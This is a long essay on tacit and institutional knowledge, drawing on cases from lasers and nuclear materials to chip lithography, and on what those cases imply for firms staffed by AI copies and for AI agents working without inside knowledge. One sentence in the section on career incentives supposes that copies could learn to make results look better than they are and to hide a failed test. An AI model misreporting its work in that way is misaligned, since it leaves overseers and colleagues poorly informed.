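In 1970, a Canadian defense laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. Someone who had already built one could build another of the simpler type in a few days. The following year, the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. For *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), he interviewed scientists at all seven and at the North American laboratories that had supplied them with information. The laser suited the study because it was easy to tell whether a laboratory had succeeded.

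Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had all visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had hired someone from one. One group inspected a working laser closely and built what it thought was an exact copy, but couldn't find out why the copy failed and gave up.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins says people missed that the wire between the laser's large, heavy capacitor and its top electrode had to be short. Scientists who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode. Those who had only a circuit diagram naturally left the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. The instructions for the electrodes were too strict. One laboratory tried to machine them to a very precise shape and found it impossible, but another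 made working electrodes by filing them roughly into shape, and an American one did so with pieces of aluminum banister rail.

Some of the gaps in the literature were deliberate. Early articles on the laser were mostly meant to establish who had been first, and one scientist told Collins he gave visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A much more detailed article appeared later, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. When Collins wrote, an American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, but had begun by phoning its authors to check the tolerances. The study is therefore good evidence that scientists leave out things others need, but weaker evidence that they couldn't have written them down.

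A later case is harder to explain by secrecy alone. Physicists at Moscow State University had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once it is set ringing, and for about 20 years no Western laboratory could match their result. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows a Glasgow group that finally did. In 1998 the group spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow, but the measurement still didn't work. Without him, the group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending one crystal and failed again. They succeeded in June 1999, after he came back for another week. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

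The visits also convinced the Glasgow physicists that the Russian result was real, so they kept going when others might have stopped. Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that people can pass on by working together, and each would call for something different if the learner were an AI copy:

| Kind of knowledge | Why the written account lacks it | What could help a copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
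| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or the journal has no room for it | Giving the expert a reason to share it |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't know what to mention, and the learner doesn't know what to ask | Watching the expert work and asking a lot of questions |
| Ostensive | Someone has to point to it, demonstrate it or let the learner feel it | Cameras and other sensors |
| Unrecognized | The expert does something important without realizing that it matters | Imitating every detail, or testing them one at a time |
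| Uncognized | People can do it without knowing how, as when they speak grammatically | Practice, or a large number of examples |

AI copies have an advantage with mismatched salience, where an engineer leaves something out because they don't realize others need to be told. The copies could ask the engineer thousands of questions, though the engineer might not have the patience to answer them all. Unrecognized knowledge is harder to capture because engineers don't know they have it, so interviews can't bring it out.

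MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, extend the argument to a field where governments have spent heavily on preserving knowledge. Using the historical record and the recollections of weapons designers, they argue that tacit knowledge is crucial there too. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the last one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and developing them again would partly mean reinventing them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, looks beyond the designers to the whole system of materials, skills and institutions that would have to be dismantled. The designers' recollections call for some caution, since experts nearing retirement may overestimate how hard they are to replace. A case in which the experts did leave offers a useful comparison.

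In the 1980s, the United States made Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its warheads. It later closed and dismantled the production plant, but needed Fogbank again after 2000 to refurbish old warheads. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems cost $69 million.

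Lost knowledge accounts for only part of this. The agency spent $22 million on fixing production, $23 million on developing an alternative material, and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant ready while it waited. GAO puts much of the blame on management. The new production plant opened about a year late, which left half the planned time for relearning the process, and the agency did less work than planned at a small pilot plant. The agency had been confident partly because it had made Fogbank before, although its own review of an earlier warhead program had warned against that reasoning.

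The NNSA disputed the account in a reply reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It denied having lost the recipe but accepted that the departure of experienced staff had made the job harder. In a separate post, the Center argued that GAO had found terrible management and no lack of expertise. But a Los Alamos National Laboratory article, quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, supports GAO's account of the staffing. Most of the people who had worked on the original process were gone, and their successors had to reconstruct it from historical records.

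The hardest part of the story to confirm is the role of an impurity. According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history site, the original material owed its quality partly to an impurity whose importance nobody had noticed, and modern cleaning methods removed it. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, which links to the Los Alamos article, also singles out the impurity, though it says people exaggerated the crisis to argue for new warheads. If the story is right, better interviews with departing staff would not have helped much, because the staff didn't know the impurity mattered.

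Thorough records can still be very useful. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that its staff continue to use detailed records of every production process at Rocky Flats, another weapons plant, which closed long ago. But these staff are weapons specialists, so they already know much of what the records leave out.

### Experts in a new workplace

Researchers can also compare the same expert's work at different organizations. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), by Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano, did this with heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, many of whom operated at more than one hospital during the same period. It analyzed 38,577 bypass operations that 203 surgeons performed at 43 hospitals in 1994 and 1995, and adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were. Patients were less likely to die if their surgeon had recently done more operations at that hospital.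 More operations at other hospitals made no significant difference.

A surgeon has the same hands and training at every hospital, so this recent practice must have improved something specific to the place, such as familiarity with its nurses, anesthetists or equipment, unless hospitals give more patients to surgeons who already do well there. The study measured the effect of a little more recent practice among people who were already experts, so it doesn't suggest that most of a surgeon's skill is tied to one hospital.

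In *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda followed about a thousand star analysts, who advise investors on which stocks to buy, at 78 American investment banks between 1988 and 1996. Analysts counted as stars if they appeared in a magazine's annual ranking, based on a poll of investors. Stars who changed banks did worse immediately and for at least five years. The decline was largest for those who went to banks with weaker capabilities and for those who moved without their teammates. Stars who went to a stronger bank had no significant decline.

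Analysts choose when to move, and someone who changes jobs at the height of a career may be about to decline anyway. Investors who vote for an analyst may also be voting partly for the bank's reputation and sales staff. Comparing movers with stars who stayed helps account for the expected decline, but not for the bank's influence on votes. The benefit of moving with teammates is harder to explain by either problem, although perhaps only the best analysts could persuade a bank to hire their whole team.

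Premature deaths are less open to such objections because they have little to do with career plans. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), by Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell, uses tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to compare American inventors whose co-inventor died prematurely with similar inventors whose co-inventor did not. Eight years after the death, the surviving inventors were earning 4% less than the comparison group. Their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were down 15%.

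Jaravel and his colleagues ruled out disruption at the firm as the main cause. The effect came mostly from close-knit teams, and the value of a collaboration seemed to grow with the time people had spent working together. This is good evidence that some know-how belongs to a pair of people, as Nelson and Winter's theory of routines would predict. But the 15% loss is moderate, and the survivors, who had eight years to find new partners, kept most of their ability to invent.

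### Copying what nobody can explain

Someone who doesn't know which details matter can try to copy all of them. Intel does this when it moves a manufacturing process from the chip factory that developed it to other factories. It used to let engineers at the new factories make what they considered improvements. Chipmaking has hundreds of steps that affect one another, so these changes often had unexpected effects, and new factories took a long time to make as many working chips as the original.

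Chris McDonald of Intel describes the solution in *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method* (1998). Engineers at the new factory must copy everything that might affect the process, unless this is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming benefit. They then compare measurements from the two factories at several stages, from the supplies that go into the machines to the finished chips, and track down the cause of any difference. Intel reports that the method greatly improved the speed and results of its transfers, but it didn't set up a control group of factories that didn't use the method.

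The method avoids Collins's problem of unrecognized knowledge. If an impurity matters and nobody knows it, a factory that uses the same supplies and cleaning methods will preserve it anyway. The British group with the failed laser had much less success because it copied what it could see, while Intel's engineers can keep going back to the original and have measurements that show where a copy has gone wrong. Intel also sends staff from new factories to work at the original one before the transfer, so the documents don't have to contain all the know-how.

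Copying exactly also preserves mistakes and slows improvement, since every change at one factory has to be repeated at the others to keep them the same. Aircraft executives told Benkard that they, too, avoid disrupting a production line, even to make it more efficient, because workers lose their routines. This policy is sensible for a factory that makes the same thing many times, but an R&D department whose copies all followed the same procedure would have trouble finding a better one.

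### From people to AI copies

An AI copy is a more exact duplicate than any factory Intel has built, and it keeps even the skills that nobody can describe. In Benkard's equation, perfect copying would raise δ to 1, meaning that nothing is forgotten. If Lockheed had built one version of the TriStar at a steady 20 a year, its experience would have leveled off at the equivalent of about 41 planes, because it would then have been forgetting as fast as it learned. If it had forgotten nothing, its experience would have reached 240 planes by the 240th, and that plane would have taken only about a third as much labor as it would have with forgetting. This estimate goes well beyond the range of Benkard's data, so it is only an illustration. But it suggests that a firm made up of copies could eventually know its own work better than a human firm with ordinary turnover.

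But δ doesn't measure how much experience there was to begin with, and new copies have never worked on the firm's pumps. They may bring useful experience from elsewhere, though Benkard thinks that no more would carry over between two different aircraft than the 70% that carried over between two versions of the TriStar.

The evidence on surgeons suggests that copies would need to become familiar with each workplace separately. But if a copy could pass on what it learned, only one would have to do this for each hospital or factory. The same applies to what the Glasgow physicists learned. Somebody had to spend those weeks beside the Russian, and an AI would need a way to watch or handle the equipment, but afterward one copy could work at Stanford and another in Glasgow.

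The evidence on Groysberg's analysts and on the inventors is encouraging for firms that copy whole teams. An AI team can move to a new project without leaving anyone behind, and its owners can save both members of a partnership so that neither has to work without the other. They can't save a human partner, such as the pump firm's machinist.

Copies also have turnover. When a better model comes out, the firm will want to replace all its copies at once. The new model can use the old copies' written notes, but it would need further training to acquire what they had learned through changes to their weights. The firm could keep some old copies running to teach the new ones, which it can rarely do with retired employees.

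Fogbank is the hardest case for copies, at least if the story of the impurity is true. If the NNSA had saved perfect copies of everyone who made the material in the 1980s, they would have remembered every step but could still have failed in the new plant, because none of them had known that the impurity mattered. More copies could have suggested more possible causes, but someone would still have had to make and test new batches to find the right one. The pump firm could have the same problem with its lighter casing. A saved copy of the designer would know that the casing cracked in cold weather. But if it cracked because the foundry had changed its sand that year and nobody noticed, the copy wouldn't know why any more than she did, and the firm would have to cast more casings to find out.

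## How large laboratories and firms divide work

If the foundry's new sand made the lighter casing crack, the explanation could have been found by combining what two people knew. Someone at the foundry had ordered the sand and a designer had seen the crack, but neither knew what the other knew. Organizations accept gaps like this because nobody can do all the research alone. A million AI copies would also have to divide their work, though not for all the same reasons.

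### Why researchers specialize

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that researchers specialize because each generation inherits more knowledge than the last and has to learn more before it can add anything. Researchers can respond by studying longer or by choosing a narrower field. Either way, each can do less alone, so research depends more on teams, and economic growth may suffer.

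Harrison (2024) looked for signs of this in AI research in *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* The average numbers of authors and references rose between 1983 and 2023 in 5,186 papers from 12 long-running journals and conferences, and in 1,422 widely cited preprints. One commenter replied that pressure to publish and changing habits of collaboration could explain the same trends, and Harrison agreed that the original post had been too confident. The essay *Against the burden of knowledge* makes the more basic objection that new discoveries often replace old knowledge and leave less to learn. For example, an engineer who designs with transistors has little need to understand vacuum tubes.

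Whatever its size, this burden is much lighter for AI copies, which all start with the same broad training. But they still lack the firm's own knowledge, which also accumulates as the firm ages.

Firms also divide work by difficulty. In Luis Garicano's 2000 theory, most workers learn to handle common problems and pass the rest to a smaller group of experts. Suppose each engineer meets one problem a day and passes 10% of them to an expert, who spends a twentieth of a day on each. One expert can then support 1 / (0.1 × 0.05) = 200 engineers, none of whom has to learn to solve the rare problems. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard (2016) fitted a model of this kind to data on law offices. They estimated that hierarchy raised output by at least 30% compared with offices where lawyers didn't specialize in this way. They called the effect substantial but not dramatic,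 because lawyers' problems are varied and the solutions usually have to fit one client. Research problems probably have the same features.

A hierarchy saves a firm from having to teach everyone everything, but teaching every copy costs almost nothing more than teaching one. A firm might still give easy problems to a cheaper model, but it would not need a few copies that know more metallurgy than the rest. It would need a hierarchy for questions about the firm itself. If the pump firm kept fifty engineers and each answered ten questions every working day, a million copies could ask one question each about every eight years. If the firm stored and shared the answers, the engineers could settle 125,000 different questions in a year, which might well be enough if the copies knew what to ask.

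### What the division costs

Fred Brooks managed the development of a large operating system at IBM and drew on that experience in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. He is best known for the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In his main example, three people have four months to do a job estimated at 12 person-months, but the first quarter takes them two months. If the estimates for the rest are right, nine person-months of work remain. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. At the end of the third month, five people have one month left to do seven person-months of work.

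Training alone doesn't make this project later. The original three people would have finished after five months, while five could finish in about four and a half. Brooks's rule holds here only if redividing the work and testing the new parts together adds more than three person-months, which is plausible for a job this size. Brooks also considers a manager who concludes that all the estimates were too low by half and adds six people. He writes that this would produce a worse product, later, than keeping the original three, in a passage quoted in Effectiviology's *Brooks’ Law*, but he leaves the calculation to the reader. For the project to finish later, the extra work would have to exceed about 27 person-months, more than the entire project at the new estimate. Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification", as Wikipedia's *Brooks's law* notes. It is a good warning about adding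 people halfway through a job that is hard to divide, but it doesn't show that large teams fail in general.

Brooks also counted the pairs of people who might have to communicate. Each of n people can pair with n − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. In an organization of 10,000, a one-minute talk with every colleague each week would take each person 167 of the week's 168 hours.

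People avoid this by dividing projects into smaller ones and letting managers handle most of the contact between them, as Northeastern University's *Combinatorial Explosion of Communication Channels* describes. The computer scientist Melvin Conway gave the usual limits for a military-style organization as one superior and about seven subordinates for each person. With those limits, the numbers are:

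| People | Possible pairs | Reporting lines | Reporting lines plus pairs who share a boss | Most steps between two people along reporting lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 31 | 3 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 393 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 9,999 | 39,990 | 10 |

Hierarchy removes more than 99.9% of the communication channels in the largest organization, but a message may have to pass through nine other people, each of whom must recognize that it matters and relay it accurately. A foundry worker has no reason to tell his manager about a change of sand unless he already suspects that it affects the casings.

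### How divisions turn into silos

An organization's communication channels also influence what it designs. Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, argued that a system's structure will copy the communication structure of the organization that designed it, a principle now known as Conway's law. People who design parts that work together must agree on how the parts connect, so if they can't talk to each other, the organization can't properly pursue any design that needs the connection. In one of his examples, a research organization assigned five people to one compiler (a program that translates code for a computer) and three to another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

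Conway's examples are anecdotes, but later researchers have tested his idea more systematically. *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies of whether ties between people match the technical links in their work. Among descriptive studies of firms and industries, 70% strongly supported this hypothesis, 22% partly supported it and 8% did not. But 56% of the descriptive studies of open collaborations, mostly software projects, did not support it. Colfer and Baldwin think digital tools gave these groups other ways to coordinate. AI copies that share a code repository would resemble such a project more than a traditional firm, so Conway's law may apply less strictly to them, at least for software.

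Matching the organization to the product makes sense as long as the product keeps the same basic design, because engineers can work on separate parts without following everything their colleagues do. It causes problems when the links between the parts change. In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Henderson and Clark distinguish knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they fit together, which they call architectural knowledge. A firm that makes ceiling fans knows about motors and blades. A portable fan uses the same components, but they affect one another in new ways, and the firm's departments, meetings and habits still suit the ceiling fan.

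Henderson and Clark studied the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. They gathered data on every development project between 1962 and 1986 and interviewed over a hundred people. The design of the machines changed four times while the core technologies stayed largely the same, and a new firm took the lead each time. Perkin-Elmer had 78% of sales in one generation but only 10% in the next, which GCA led with 55%. In the generation after that, GCA had 12% and Nikon had 70%, though those machines had not been on sale for long.

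The leading firms had enough skilled engineers and money. Kasper Instruments made good machines that pressed the patterned mask against the wafer. When customers began to want a small gap between the two, Kasper slightly modified its existing gap-setting mechanism. That mechanism had barely affected the old machines' performance, but in the new ones it had to hold the gap precisely while other parts moved. When customers complained, Kasper blamed their handling of the wafers, which had usually been the cause before. Its engineers examined a much better machine from Canon and dismissed it as a copy of their own. GCA later dismissed Nikon's machine as a copy too. GCA had organized its engineers by component, so few of them were responsible for understanding how Nikon had improved the connections between components.

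Kasper had other troubles, including several changes of top management, and people who explain a failure years later may make it sound more orderly than it was. Still, a similar pattern in four transitions is fairly good evidence that inside knowledge can mislead. Pump engineers who had spent twenty years with heavy casings might blame a light casing's failure on the causes they already knew. A copy without their experience could do better, but a copy that had learned everything from the firm's records might repeat their mistakes. The firm could run both and compare their explanations, which is much harder to do with people.

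### Team size and new ideas

If large groups mostly refined existing ideas, extra copies would be worth less for discoveries than for routine development. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, seemed to find evidence of this in more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. They used a disruption index:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

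F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. A high score means later researchers use the new paper without going back to the work it built on.

Disruption scores fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Almost two-thirds of this decline remained when Wu and his colleagues compared papers by the same author and accounted for the papers' content.

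However, the index also falls when a paper has more references, and larger teams cite more. Suppose 120 papers cite a new paper, 20 of them also cite one of its references, and 80 others cite its references but not the paper itself. The score is (100 − 20)/200, or 0.4. With a longer reference list, perhaps 40 of the 120 papers would share a reference and 400 others would cite only the references. The score would be 0.08, although the discovery would be the same.

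Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli controlled for the numbers of references and citations and found that larger teams scored slightly higher on the disruption index. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that this result came from counting only five years of citations, because small teams' work often takes longer to attract attention. When Lin, Li and Wu counted citations over ten years or more, larger teams again scored lower.

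In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) tried another correction, deleting references at random until papers by teams of different sizes had similar numbers. Disruption then rose with team size whether they counted citations over two years, thirty years or an unlimited period, which makes the reply from Lin and colleagues less convincing. They also proposed an index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. The average rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

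The new index is very good at distinguishing Nobel Prize papers and other recognized breakthroughs from other papers, while the old one does this poorly. But the new index also tends to give higher scores to papers with more citations, and both breakthroughs and papers by large teams get many citations. It may therefore measure fame as well as disruption. The original finding now looks too fragile to support the claim that large groups can't produce new ideas. None of these studies shows what would happen if someone added more people, or a million AI copies, to a given team.

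### Three records of research organizations

The transistor, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography and the AI model DeepSeek-R1 came from organizations with very different amounts of experience:

| | Bell Labs: the transistor | ASML: EUV lithography | DeepSeek: R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | About six researchers at the center, in a laboratory of several thousand | About 25,000 employees by 2019, plus suppliers | About 200 |
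| Time | About two years, from 1945 to December 1947 | 22 years, from 1997 to volume production in 2019 | About 18 months, from 2023 to January 2025 |
| Earlier work | Over ten years of semiconductor research at Bell | Experiments in Japan and the United States from the 1980s | Published AI research and a hedge fund's computing clusters |

Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, the American telephone company. In 1945 the physicist William Shockley designed a semiconductor amplifier that should have worked but didn't. John Bardeen, a theorist in his group, suggested that electrons trapped at the material's surface were blocking the effect. He tested this with Walter Brattain, an experimenter, and by the end of 1947 the two had a working device of a different design. They could also rely on other specialists at Bell Labs. Its metallurgists had learned to control impurities in silicon, and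 Russell Ohl had discovered in 1940 that a junction between two regions with different impurities responded to light.

However, much of the necessary knowledge came from outside Bell. European physicists had worked out the quantum theory of solids, and a group at Purdue University had developed high-quality germanium for wartime radar. Two German physicists with experience of radar detectors, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, independently built a similar device near Paris in 1948. Bell's inside knowledge may therefore have sped up the invention itself by only months.

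Hands-on experience was worth more in manufacturing. In 1952 Bell gave a nine-day course, including a factory tour, to companies that had each paid $25,000 toward transistor patent licenses. Texas Instruments also hired Gordon Teal, a Bell specialist in growing crystals, and was selling silicon transistors by 1954. As with the lasers Collins studied, documents helped, but other firms also wanted to see the work and hire someone who could do it.

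ASML, a Dutch company founded in 1984, later took the lead in lithography from Nikon. Chipmakers wanted light with a shorter wavelength to print smaller patterns. Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second.

No single company knew how to make every part of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Researchers in Japan made early EUV images in the 1980s. American national laboratories developed the technology further with a group of chip companies, whose program ASML joined in 1999. The German company Zeiss made the mirrors, Trumpf made the lasers, and Cymer in California worked on the light source, which remained too weak for years. In 2012, the largest chipmakers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, invested in ASML. ASML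 bought Cymer the next year, which brought work on the light source into the company that built the machine.

ASML's own knowledge was largely what Henderson and Clark call architectural, meaning knowledge of how the source, mirrors and moving parts affected one another. Its engineers could learn much of this only from complete machines. The first test machines went to research centers in 2006, the first ones meant for chipmakers followed in 2010, and volume production began in 2019. More engineers could have tried more light sources at once, but they couldn't have learned from a complete machine before it was built. Even perfect copies of ASML's whole staff would also have lacked knowledge held by its suppliers, such as how Zeiss polishes mirrors.

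DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely known model trained to reason at length before answering. R1 came close to o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. OpenAI had not published its method, but other researchers knew from o1 that the approach worked, much as the visits from Moscow convinced the Glasgow physicists that their target was real.

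DeepSeek started with the resources of High-Flyer, which had already bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips and knew how to run large computing clusters. It could also learn from published work on transformers (the type of network behind most language models) and from open models. It then built on its own results in several papers within a year, including a way to reduce the memory a model needs and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less computation. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, not earlier research or failed experiments.

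Some of DeepSeek's knowledge may also have come from rivals' models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. If that is true, DeepSeek's speed is weaker evidence that a newcomer can work everything out alone. It would also show how easily a competitor can acquire know-how from an AI laboratory through its models' outputs.

### AI research and chipmaking

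AI research probably depends less on accumulated institutional knowledge than chipmaking does. Most of its work is already in text, researchers can repeat many experiments within days, and a new employee can run a former colleague's code. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) ranked 30 fields by how much physical work their papers involved, based on 120 abstracts from each. AI had the tenth-lowest score, and materials chemistry, which is closer to chipmaking, had the eighteenth-lowest. Physical work is only a rough guide to institutional knowledge, but it is usually harder to record and slower to repeat.

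DeepSeek is one successful company, and it was catching up, which is easier than leading because others have already shown which approach works. Large training runs also involve many choices about data and equipment that companies keep secret. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers at rival laboratories more than $100 million, so it must have thought they had rare knowledge or skills. That suggests the valuable know-how is mostly in people's heads and can move with them. An organization whose strength lay mainly in its routines would lose less when individuals left.

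AI companies also buy a great deal of institutional knowledge in the form of chips. Neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI has to know how to focus EUV light, because Nvidia's suppliers already do, so a young laboratory can move quickly as long as it can get the chips. A million AI copies could probably take over much of an AI company's software research before they could replace the engineers at ASML and its suppliers, and the copies' progress would still depend on what those engineers could produce.

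### Human limits that copies would escape

Copies escape the limit of narrow expertise most completely. A human team needs a metallurgist and a seal designer because few people are both, while any copy could do either job. Copies could also read faster than people, and Harrison suggests that a human-level AI could avoid the burden of knowledge by reading every relevant publication instantly. But a copy that can work with only 2,000 pages at a time must still choose which ones. Copies working from different pages would therefore become specialists of a sort, though the firm could change a copy's specialty in seconds by giving it different files.

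This would make reorganizing much easier. Conway observed that the first design is almost never the best, so an organization should be able to change its communication structure as its ideas change. People resist such changes because they lose colleagues, status and work they understand. GCA could have moved its engineers from component groups to groups that studied the connections between components, but they would have needed time to learn the new jobs. A firm of AI copies could try both structures on the same problem and keep whichever worked better.

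Copies could also relieve the shortage of good leaders. In Fourie's model, a laboratory's output is C^(1−β) · X^β, where C is the leader's judgment and X is the amount of work others do. With β at 0.6, a thousand times as much work under the same leader produces only about 63 times the output. If the owners could copy the leader too, they could run a thousand laboratories and get a thousand times the output. Trammell's objection applies here, because this assumes that the laboratories would find a thousand different useful things to do.

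Career incentives may still distort research done by AI copies, because the people in charge of the copies have careers to protect even if the copies do not. Conway noted that managers gain prestige from large budgets and get blamed if they miss a deadline without having used all their staff, so they assign too many people to a design. They also prefer an established contractor to a promising new one, because the established contractor's failure is easier to excuse. A research director whose standing depends on how many copies she runs has the same reason to use too many. Training could also teach copies to make their results look better than they are, and a copy that hid a failed test would leave the others poorly informed.

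## How AI agents fare without inside knowledge

A capable engineer who has never seen the pump firm's drawings will work more slowly than the people who drew them. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measured this difference for software in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed staff and skilled contractors on a few real problems in METR's own code, which the staff maintained and the contractors had never worked on. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

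The comparison was very small, and the maintainers may also have been better programmers. But it affects how to read claims about AI agents' abilities, because METR usually rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes people who are new to it. An agent that can do ten-hour tasks by that measure may be doing work an insider could finish in 33 minutes to two hours.

The range also fits the earlier assumption that a copy without inside knowledge might be a tenth as productive as an experienced researcher, which would roughly halve the pace of progress in Davidson and Houlden's model. However, the contractors could eventually solve their problems by reading the code, whereas an outsider could study the pump firm's drawings indefinitely without learning that the foundry had changed its sand.

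### Developers who know their projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial of how much AI helps people who already have inside knowledge. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20%.

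The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers already knew well, and developers complained that the AI missed unwritten facts about their projects. For an expert in early 2025, briefing an AI and correcting its work often took longer than doing the job alone. The models' unreliability also contributed to the slowdown, and developers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions.

By February 2026, METR (2026) had data suggesting that newer models sped developers up. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. The trial probably understated the benefit, because some developers refused to work without AI or withheld the tasks they most wanted to use it for.

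The projects' unwritten knowledge had not become easier to find in the meantime. Better models seem to make up for some of what they don't know by reading more of the code and making fewer mistakes.

One way to avoid the recruitment problem is to give every participant AI and vary the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is a big gain, but everyone worked on the same self-contained script, so the pilot can't show whether the gain would be as large in a codebase with many local conventions.

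Insiders also judge finished work by standards that an outsider may not know. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automated tests. The tests check what the code does, but maintainers also care about how it fits with the rest of the project. METR cautions that agents might do better with human feedback, which a new human contributor would normally get.

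### Writing the knowledge down

Many software projects now include a file of instructions for AI agents, often named AGENTS.md, that covers how to build and test the code and which conventions to follow. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents on problems from real projects with and without such a file. The projects' developers wrote some of the files, and an AI wrote others after reading the code. *SkillsBench* (2026) made a similar comparison for written instructions on how to do particular kinds of work, using 84 tasks in fields from software to healthcare. The results can be compared with those of Mirtaheri and colleagues on a small model's own past attempts.

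| What the agents received | Who produced it | Effect on success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance file for the project | The project's developers | About 4% higher |
| Guidance file for the project | An AI that had read the code | About 3% lower |
| Instructions for a kind of work | People | 16 percentage points higher |
| Instructions for a kind of work | The agent, before it started | No benefit on average |
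| Records of past successes in the repository | The agent, from experience | 20 percentage points higher |

An agent gains little when another copy summarizes code that it could read itself. The developers' files can include information missing from the code, and records of past attempts show what happened when an agent tried something. In *SkillsBench*, human-written instructions raised success rates by about 52 points in healthcare but by less than 5 in software engineering, which the models' training already covers well. At the pump firm, an AI-written digest of the archive would probably help much less than a single page from the designer who remembers the casing.

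In the experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, both kinds of file made the agents more than 20% more expensive to run, because the agents followed instructions that the problem didn't require. By contrast, Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, found that the agents' median running time fell by 29% with a guidance file, based on 124 code changes from ten projects. The contents of the file probably matter more than whether there is one, so Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only minimal requirements.

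### Agents at OpenAI

AI laboratories can let agents read their internal code, logs and documents, and the researcher who hands over a task can explain it, so these agents are in a much better position than the copies at the pump firm would be. The November installment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. It also notes that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate.

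OpenAI's staff now learn from agents some of what they used to learn from one another. In the September installment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), colleagues report that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, people didn't take their questions to another human-run channel.

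The drop in questions is fairly strong evidence that agents can learn company-specific knowledge when it is in code and logs, because researchers whose experiments stayed broken would presumably go back to asking people. It doesn't prove that the agents' answers are good, though, and the teams that built the infrastructure are still there to deal with whatever the agents fail to fix.

Agents also still rely on the researchers who use them. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

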